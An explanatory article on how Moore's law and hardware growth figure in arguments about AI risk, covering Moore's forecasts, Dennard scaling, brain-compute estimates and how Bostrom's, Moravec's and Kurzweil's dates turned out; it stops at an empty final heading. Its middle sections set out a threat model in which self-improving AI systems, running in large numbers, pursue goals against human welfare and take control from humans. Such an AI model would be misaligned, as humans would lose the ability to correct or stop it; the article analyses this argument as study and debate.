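# Moore's law as a premise in arguments about AI risk

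## What Moore's law says and where it enters arguments about AI risk

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip, when chosen to minimize the cost per component, doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, an American engineer who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, put that interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Many people now use the phrase for almost any exponential growth in computing. In that looser sense, it has become a premise in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The reasoning is that computers will keep growing more powerful, so machines will at some point match human thinking and then far surpass it, perhaps with disastrous results for humans. The hardware premise in such an argument is that computing power will keep growing fast enough to support the next step. Whether that premise holds depends a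 good deal on which kind of growth the step needs.

### Components at the lowest cost

In 1965, when integrated circuits (many components on one piece of silicon) were only a few years old, the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains his prediction in terms of the cost per component. A simple circuit needs much the same silicon and packaging however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each. Past a certain point, the yield (the share of circuits that work) drops and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit in 1965, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number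 had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per circuit by 1975.

The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that Moore's modest extrapolation was a line through five data points. The Caltech professor Carver Mead later called it a "law," according to *Moore's Law* by the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering.

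Moore's law was also a claim about economics as much as physics. Physics limits how small a component can get, but the number that doubled was the number of components it was economical to put on one chip. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to perfect yields, and thought manufacturers could raise them as far as the returns justified. The trend can therefore fail because components stop shrinking or because shrinking them stops being profitable. By the 1990s the second possibility worried him more than it had before. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that a typical production tool cost Intel about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Revenue could not keep pace with such costs for long, and he suspected that "financial realities" would set the speed of progress. Intel's current definition, in its *Press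 Kit*, still refers to cost, describing a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two after analyzing what had driven growth since 1959. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) splits the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip into three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "cleverness", meaning device and circuit designs that wasted less space. Little wasted space remained, so he expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. With mainly larger chips and finer lines left to drive growth, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end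 of the decade.

Looking back in 1995, Moore found that the slowdown had begun immediately. His forecast had delayed it by five years because he knew of memory chips in development at Intel, but those chips never reached the market. He also found that the industry had since followed the two surviving factors more closely than his two-year figure. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is about one doubling every 21 months.

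Popular accounts often give a doubling time of 18 months, a figure that appears in neither of Moore's two forecasts. Over 20 years, a doubling time of 12 months produces 20 doublings, or growth of about 1,000,000 times. Doubling every 18 months produces a little over 13 doublings, or about 10,000 times, and doubling every 24 months produces 10, or about 1,000 times. If an argument requires a millionfold increase in computing, that increase would take 20, 30 or 40 years at these three rates.

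### Why clock speeds stalled while density grew

For about three decades the loose reading of Moore's law did little harm, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, explained why, and the relationship they described is known as Dennard scaling. Suppose engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by some factor κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the transistor works as before. Each circuit now covers 1/κ² of its former area, responds in 1/κ of the time and draws 1/κ² of the power. Because area and power shrink equally, the power per unit of area does not change, and engineers can fill the freed space with more circuits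 without making the chip run hotter.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report on why processors had stopped getting much faster, gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ from one generation of chips to the next. Since 1.4² is about 2, each generation brought twice as many transistors on a chip of roughly the same size and cost. Each transistor switched about 1.4 times as fast. The energy for one switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge needed per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it fell by a factor of κ³, to a little over a third of its previous value.

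Dennard and colleagues had already identified the leakage that would end this scaling. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and this leakage does not scale down with everything else. It depends on temperature and on the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on. According to the National Research Council, leakage rises about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold by 100 millivolts. When thresholds were near 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter. As thresholds fell along with the supply voltage, leakage became a significant part of a chip's power consumption, and in the early 2000s the lowering of voltages slowed dramatically.

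A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed (the number of steps it takes per second) times the square of its supply voltage. If the voltage cannot fall, a faster clock produces more heat, and air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip. Designers also had less room to increase clock speeds because they had already raised them faster than Dennard's rules allowed (Horowitz 2014). Around 2004, clock speeds nearly stopped rising. Single-processor performance, which the National Research Council measured by clock rate, had been growing about 100-fold per decade, and the council forecast growth of about twofold per decade after 2004.

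Transistor counts kept growing during this time. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 processor from 2004 with a later Intel chip. The later chip has about 1.4 billion transistors, compared with 125 million, and a lower power rating, but its clock is only marginally faster. Its designers used many of the extra transistors to build four processor cores. Multiple cores help programs whose work can be split into parts that run at the same time, but they do much less for programs that must run step by step.

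Since then, "computing power keeps growing" has been an ambiguous claim. It can refer to at least six quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can part from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per unit of chip area | It kept rising after clock speeds stalled |
| Cost per transistor | The price of a chip divided by its transistor count | It can stop falling if denser chips cost more to make |
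| Clock speed | Steps that a processor takes per second | It depends on voltage and heat as well as size |
| Energy per operation | Energy that one calculation uses | It can get worse when designers pursue speed |
| Price-performance | Computation that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys | Electricity and cooling cost money too |
| Total computing power used for AI | All the computation that goes into training and running AI systems | It can grow through spending alone |

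Density is closest to what Moore measured, though he counted components per chip, and some of the growth in that count came from larger chips. Speed and energy efficiency were in conflict well before 2004. The National Research Council reports that the Pentium 4 is about six times as fast as Intel's older i486 if both use the same manufacturing technology, but it draws 23 times the power, so each instruction uses about four times the energy. Price-performance partly reflects this tradeoff. By 2011 the cost of a function on a chip was falling faster than its power consumption, and for many computers power had become the limit on how much performance a dollar could buy.

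The usual unit for the last two rows is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP per second, or FLOPS, measures speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train one AI model. It is roughly price-performance multiplied by the money spent on computation. Moore's law does not describe that spending, and a developer who spends ten times as much gets ten times the training compute even if chips have not improved.

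### Where hardware enters the argument

In the same year as Moore's article, the statistician I. J. Good described what has become the central idea in many arguments about AI risk. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design better machines than humans can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into a numbered argument that runs from human-level AI to AI somewhat above the human level, and from there to AI far above it, barring disasters or a decision to stop. An argument for risk has to add something about power and about goals:

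1. Developers will build AI that matches humans at intellectual work, AI research included.
2. That AI will help to build better AI, and so on, until AI is far beyond the human level.
3. AI systems of that kind, running in large numbers, will be able to do things that humans cannot prevent or undo.
4. The goals of those systems will conflict with human welfare.
5. Therefore humans face a catastrophe, or the permanent loss of control over their future.

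Most proponents would attach a probability to each step and claim only that the risk is serious. Hardware can enter the argument at steps 1, 2 and 3, with a different role at each.

At step 1, Moore's law bears on when human-level AI arrives. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, sets out a "hardware argument" and finds variants of it in several earlier writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this argument, Moore's law will make processors with human-level capacity cheap by, say, 2040; such processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years; and human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. The relevant trend is price-performance, since the processors have to be cheap. But the argument depends heavily on the 30-year step, because somebody still has to find the software. One proposed way around that is whole brain emulation, running a detailed computer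 model of a particular brain so that it thinks as the brain did. Somebody would still have to scan and understand the brain, which more transistors alone would not achieve.

At step 2, hardware affects how fast AI improves once it has reached the human level. Writers on AI risk call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it "takeoff", which is fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In *New report*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, treats this as a question of reinvestment. He asks how much further an AI improves when it puts its work into hardware, through more computing power or faster computers, or into better algorithms.

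The purest hardware version is the speed explosion, in which AI systems design faster chips, run on them, and so design the next generation sooner. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who has since marked the essay obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps far above the speed of human thought.

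The arithmetic works only if the designers' thinking is the only thing that takes time. Yudkowsky probes this in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking how much later Intel's next chips would arrive if its engineers had only ten-year-old computers, and how much sooner if they had computers from ten years ahead. If, for illustration, one year of each two-year cycle went into thinking and the other into building and testing, faster designers would shorten the cycle to 18 months, then 15, but never below a year. Growth would speed up without exploding. Chalmers introduces the starting assumption as the familiar observation that processing speed doubles regularly, but for single processors this had stopped being true about six years before he published. An AI that could spread its thinking over many processors might still get faster, but one that had to think in a long chain of steps would gain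 little from extra cores.

Chalmers notes that an intelligence explosion does not need a speed explosion, since better algorithms might produce one on unchanged hardware. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases a more recent version of the argument on AI that can accelerate research. Its abstract suggests that such AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

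At step 3 the issue is how many copies of an AI system can run, which is the total computing power divided by what each copy needs. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS to work at a human pace (an invented figure), a data centre that delivers 10¹⁸ FLOPS can run 1,000 of them. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff had also considered this "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Companies can raise total computing power by buying more chips as well as better ones. Algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a method needs for a given level of performance) matters equally, since halving what each copy needs doubles the number of copies. Copies also matter at step 2 if they do AI research, so a large stock of chips could speed up takeoff even when no single AI thinks faster.

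Step 4, on goals, has no hardware premise. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) treats the "Explosion thesis" and the "Unfriendliness thesis" as separate claims, each with its own supporting arguments. If two AIs differ only in whether they care about human welfare, running a thousand copies of either takes the same chips. Someone who expects Moore's law to continue for another fifty years therefore still has to argue that the resulting systems would want something harmful, and showing that Moore's law has already ended would not show that AI systems would be safe.

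## The case for extrapolating hardware growth

The hardware argument extrapolates the growth of computing power to estimate when machines will match the human brain's computing power and so have the hardware for human-level AI. The strongest form of the argument adds that AI has improved about as fast as researchers' computers have, so the software should not arrive long after the hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all made arguments of this kind between the 1970s and 2005. Enough of the dates they predicted have passed to compare their predictions with what happened.

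### How much computation a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is simple enough to compare with a computer program's. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it updates them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. (He wrote this as 100 million MIPS, one MIPS being a million instructions per second.)

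Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case the two figures agree. This is a weak check, since nobody had measured that efficiency. An efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible and would have raised the estimate tenfold.

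The result also depends on how one scales up from the retina. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹². In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that such a thin and specialized tissue could represent the rest of the brain. He counted signals between cortical columns (groups of about 100 neurons) and got 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that the retina's peculiarities could bias his own estimate in either direction.

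Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and derived an upper bound from the brain's connections. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. His bounds differ a thousandfold because of a disagreement about what a program has to reproduce. If it must simulate every neuron, it needs roughly the upper figure. If it can replace a group of 1,000 neurons with a routine that needs less computation and produces the same output, the lower figure may be enough. Kurzweil drew a similar distinction in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second if a machine only has to reproduce what each region does, and at 10¹⁹ if it has to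 capture the important details of every neuron and connection.

| Operations per second | Basis of the estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Switching operations | Moravec, early 1970s |
| 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count | Moravec, mid-1980s |
| 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | Moravec, 1998 |
| 10¹⁶ | Signals between cortical columns | Sandberg, 1998 |
| 10¹⁶ | Function of each brain region | Kurzweil, 2005 |
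| 10¹⁷ | Signals at every synapse | Bostrom, 1998 |
| 10¹⁹ | Detailed behaviour of every connection | Kurzweil, 2005 |

These estimates differ by a factor of up to ten million, or about 23 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is a difference of 35 years. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a 1992 workshop where the range was even wider. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, most accepted Moravec's view that parity was ten to forty years away, and a few thought computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The question remains open. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough, but gave some weight to figures many orders of magnitude higher.

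Advocates of extrapolation have a good reply, though it holds only while computing power keeps doubling. They can point out that a tenfold error in the hardware target shifts the forecast date by only 3.3 doublings. Bostrom accordingly noted that raising his upper bound tenfold would delay the date by just three to five years.

### Why the growth might continue

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law were already old by 1998. According to Moravec, experienced engineers in the mid-1970s often warned in print that chips were near their limits. The finest details were about 3 micrometers across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and heat, stray signals and statistical variation between tiny components all looked hard to overcome. Manufacturers then adopted shorter wavelengths, lower voltages, better insulators and more efficient transistors, and progress sped up.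 Many of these solutions had stayed in research laboratories until someone had a financial reason to develop them. When similar warnings appeared in 1996 about details of 0.1 micrometers, Moravec expected the same to happen again.

He also argued that the trend is older than the chip. He estimated that the computation available at a given cost rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, on mechanical and electromechanical calculators, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Kurzweil (2002), in *Where will technology lead us?*, made this longer trend central to his case. He plotted 49 machines from the previous century and found exponential growth through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. On this view, price-performance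 would keep growing after transistors stopped shrinking. Critics answer that each technology follows an S-curve that eventually flattens, and that nothing guarantees a successor will arrive in time.

Kurzweil also claimed that the growth rate itself rises. In Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, he gave the doubling time of speed per unit cost as three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year at the time of writing. His "law of accelerating returns" is meant to explain why. Let W be the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and V the speed of computation that a unit of money buys. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then

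dW/dt = cW

for some constant c, and both quantities grow exponentially. If the resources that people put into computation also grow exponentially, W grows as the exponential of an exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed feedback. Suppose instead that dW/dt is proportional to Wᵃ. If a is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, as Kurzweil notes in his appendix. He set that case aside because matter and energy appear to be finite. If a is below 1, as it would be if new ideas got steadily harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. With a = ½, for instance, W grows only as the square of time. We can't determine from the derivation which case we are in. Kurzweil relied on historical data for that, so his law is a curve fitted to past price-performance, plus a suggested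 mechanism. It is hard to see how that mechanism could apply to 1910, when calculators contributed very little to the design of new calculators.

Bostrom relied on the same history but trusted it less. He agreed that computing had survived several changes of technology, and that chip makers help keep Moore's law true by using it to decide what to develop. But he thought the law "probably hasn't got much predictive power beyond, say, the next fifteen years," or after about 2012. Processor speed might well keep doubling after that, but a forecaster would have to show this from physics and engineering rather than from the trend. Because computing power might grow by means other than smaller transistors, he proposed redefining Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In a postscript of 2000 he repeated that what matters is how much computing power, say,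 $100 million can buy rather than how fast a single processor runs, so his later argument is about price-performance as defined here.

### From a trend and a target to a date

Bostrom's calculation is the easiest to follow and check. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The number of doublings needed to reach a target is log₂(target ÷ starting point). A target of 10¹⁴ operations per second is about 67 times the starting point, so reaching it takes 6.1 doublings. Hardware would reach the target in about 2004 if the doubling time is 12 months and 2007 if it is 18 months, close to Bostrom's published range of 2004 to 2008.

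For 10¹⁷ the ratio is about 67,000, or 16 doublings, which gives about 2014 and 2022. Bostrom printed 2015 and 2024. He doesn't explain the difference, but he probably used the unrounded product of his brain estimate, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes 17.3 doublings and gives the dates he printed. The difference of a year or two matters less than the fact that all these dates for the upper estimate fall after 2012, outside the period in which he trusted the trend.

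Bostrom concluded that the hardware for human-level AI would probably exist by 2025, and that leading AI laboratories would have it within another ten years. His "wild guess" about the software was that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them in about fifteen years. In the paper's abstract, he said he would outline a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, he wrote that one could also make a case against, and that all things considered he put the probability of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 below 50 percent.

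Moravec chose a different threshold because he thought price mattered more than record performance. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when human workers were so plentiful. Machines of human ability would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) put a high-end personal computer at about 1,000 MIPS, which allows a rough check of that date. Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is 100,000 times that, or 16.6 doublings. Counting from 2000, personal computers would reach it in 2017, 2025 or 2033 if performance doubled every 12, 18 or 24 months. Moravec believed performance was then doubling every 12 months, so his date allowed for some slowing.

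Kurzweil reaches his two best-known dates by the same kind of reasoning. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records his repeated predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the 2045 event the Singularity, a word Vinge had used for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the old rules useless for prediction. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045. Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computation, so each year's spending will add 10²⁶ calculations per second. That equals his estimate for all living human brains, at 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so the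 same yearly spending will add a billion times humanity's total. AI Impacts observes that this is largely an extrapolation from hardware plus a guess about how much computation would disrupt human society. The reconstruction includes no reason for choosing a ratio of a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion.

Vinge said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said he based this view "largely" on the steady progress of hardware, but he published no calculation.

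The trend can also bear on what happens after AI reaches human level. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed a doubling time of two years, which he considered conservative, and reasoned that AIs could think over a hundred times faster than humans within fourteen years of reaching human level. Seven doublings in that time would give a 128-fold increase. He thought software improvements could bring this about sooner, but allowed that AI research might run into diminishing returns. As with the speed explosion, the argument holds only if an AI's thinking divides well among processors. Bostrom had some reason to be optimistic about this, since the brain consists of billions of slow parts working at once.

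### Whether AI keeps pace with the hardware

Predicting when hardware will reach a given speed matters only if AI improves along with it. Moravec argued that it does, starting with his own field, robotics. At 1 MIPS, robots could track a white line; at 10 MIPS, programs could follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs did; at 100 MIPS, vehicles could follow roads. He found similar steps in speech recognition and in reading printed text.

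He then used the idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, roughly an insect's level on his scale. Research groups had less to spend on machines as prices fell, so they moved from computers costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations that ran at about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognize speech, read text and drive cars across the country. If he was right, AI progressed slowly for thirty years because researchers lacked computing power, and that slow progress is little evidence of how hard intelligence is to program.

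Hanson's commentary contains the best early objection. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because these fields seemed limited by computing power. Most researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Evidence that progress tracks hardware in the first kind of field is therefore only weak evidence about the second. Hanson also asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it depends on the typical one, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

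Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge, so his opponents had misjudged their own problems. He answered the second question with a small model. Suppose human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS and the price of computation halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations will have the necessary machines in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget will have them in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the day. Under this model, though, researchers still have to do a great deal of experimenting, however fast their computers are.

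In 1993, Vinge already expected software development to involve many false starts, so that machines would match human intelligence only after their hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. By 2005 he was advising an audience of programmers not to believe any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several scenarios instead (Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*). He suggested, half-jokingly, an alternative to Moore's law, which he repeated in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in what software can do, with each thousandfold improvement in hardware adding the same amount.

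*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a future in which people never work out how to "do the software". Large projects fail, customers stop paying for faster chips that they can't exploit, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends without reaching any physical barrier. This reverses the usual argument, because disappointing software stops hardware growth. Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

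### How the forecasts turned out

The supercomputer forecasts did very well. In October 2005, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passing his lower estimate within the predicted range. The first result above 10¹⁷ FLOPS on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers on a standard benchmark, came in June 2018 from Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That was halfway between 2014 and 2022, the dates his inputs imply. Over the whole period the record doubled about every 15 months. But the TOP500 measures the total speed of one machine, and part of this growth came from governments paying for more processors, so it doesn't show that computation per dollar grew as fast.

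Graphics cards allow a price comparison, since they turned out to be the cheapest source of the arithmetic that AI uses. Moravec's $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,950 in early 2025, when Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 card at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia rated the card at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS, almost exactly Moravec's figure. The match slightly overstates his accuracy, because a card is not a complete computer and its operations are less versatile than the general instructions he counted. Memory is the bigger problem. Moravec expected a brain to need a megabyte for every MIPS, or 10¹⁴ bytes, and Bostrom argued that memory would almost certainly be no harder to provide than speed. The card has 32 gigabytes, about a 3,000th of Moravec's estimate.

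Kurzweil expected computation to become much cheaper than it did. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. Adjusted for inflation since 2005, that sum would have bought Nvidia's RTX 4090, which is rated at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOPS, about 120 times too slow. The card is several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, but it still falls short. Kurzweil had expected computation per dollar to be doubling in less than a year by then. If his curve was right for 2005, it has actually doubled closer to every 20 months since.

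| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ (Bostrom) | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 (Moravec) | 2020s | About 2025 for speed, far off for memory |
| 10¹⁶ for $1,000 (Kurzweil) | About 2023 | Too slow by a factor of about 120 |
| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
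| AI able to do all that humans can (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Still open |

The record of AI looks quite different. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in 2005, when supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate, or in 2008. An essay published by Edge (2013) looked back at Vinge's forecast and said that "all the symptoms are absent". By June 2018, when Summit passed the upper estimate, AI programs could beat the best humans at Go and translate passably, but none could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. That month OpenAI published its first GPT language model, trained on eight graphics processors. By 2025, AI systems could write working software, and the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it played a persona. Kurzweil's forecast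 for 2029 requires more than that, but it looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005.

Brain-scale hardware was therefore not enough. For about a decade the world had at least one computer above Moravec's figure and nothing resembling human-level AI. Part of the explanation is that AI researchers had to wait for access to such machines, as Moravec and Bostrom had predicted. Another part is that their hardware estimates covered running a mind but not training it. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken Blue Gene/L 38 years at full speed and Summit about a month. Even with a learning method as good as the brain's, a machine that exactly matched the brain's speed would take about twenty years to learn what a twenty-year-old knows. Both Bostrom and Moravec did foresee the need for training. Bostrom said that an AI modeled on the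 brain would start with a toddler's ability to learn and need an education, and Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the training once for all the copies.

Whether the hardware was necessary is harder to settle. Taken literally, the claim that a machine must match the brain's operations per second before it can match a person's work looks wrong for many tasks. A language model performs about two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers) for each word or piece of a word it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 such pieces per second uses about 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

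A looser version of the claim holds up much better. The methods that finally worked needed far more computation for training than any AI researcher could have bought in 1998, so someone who had thought of GPT-3 that year could not have built it. Cheap hardware also helped people find these methods, because it let many of them run many experiments. In 2012, for example, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two consumer graphics cards.

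Moravec wrongly assumed, however, that everyone would wait for cheap hardware rather than spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate a human. Companies spent the money because one trained model can serve millions of customers. AI developers therefore got their computing power earlier than they would have by waiting for Moore's law to lower its price to $1,000.

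## Arguments that do not assume Moore's law

By 2012, supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed for seven years, and nobody had built anything close to a human-level AI. Some of the writers most worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, had already stopped basing their arguments on hardware growth. In a 1996 essay, he used the growth of computing speed to predict a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends.

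In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people had conflated under the word "singularity". Accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil, is the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress and follows curves that forecasters can extend. The event horizon, from Vinge, is the idea that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds smarter than ours. The intelligence explosion, from Good, is the idea that minds able to design better minds will start a chain of improvements. Good's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves continuing, because it concerns what happens once a machine can do AI research. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict when such a machine will exist. Anyone who believes that AI will endanger people this century, but does not rely on the hardware trend, needs some other reason to expect human-level AI that soon.

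### Many paths instead of one story

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon tried to supply such a reason in a 2012 book chapter. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion could well follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything humans value. Near the beginning they list what they "will not assume", starting with the claim that Moore's law will continue. They also do not assume that hardware determines how fast software improves, that faster computers think faster, that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, or that AI progress will speed up.

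Some writers leave Moore's law out of their arguments about AI risk because a detailed story about the future can be improbable even if each of its steps is probable. Suppose an argument requires five things to happen, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it. The probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Removing an unnecessary step therefore makes the conclusion more probable, and "Moore's law will continue" looked to these writers like an unnecessary step.

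Muehlhauser and Salamon looked for "convergent outcomes", which can come about in several different ways, instead of telling one story. Their examples are the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets. Each additional path makes the outcome more likely. If n independent paths each have probability p of leading to an outcome, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four paths at 30 percent each, that is 76 percent.

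They added that people tend to underestimate outcomes of this kind, citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. One bet paid out for drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 48 percent, yet most people preferred it to an even bet. Another bet paid out for drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. The chance of that is 52 percent, yet most people preferred the even bet. People therefore overestimated the chance of seven successes in a row and underestimated the chance of at least one success in seven tries. However, the errors were only a few percentage points, and the draws were independent.

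In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser asked readers of an online forum for comments before publication. One reader who had never read an article about AI did not know what it meant to avoid assuming Moore's law and could not see how the conclusion about this century followed from the section meant to support it. Another found the phrase "a significant probability" too vague and wanted a probability for each date.

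I think of these as complaints about style only until one writes out the calculation.

 Let M stand for the continuation of Moore's law. Then

P(AI) = P(AI | M) × P(M) + P(AI | not M) × P(not M)

An author who does not assume that Moore's law will continue still needs to estimate the chance of human-level AI if hardware growth slows. Muehlhauser and Salamon do not give a number for this chance.

### What hardware still does in the argument

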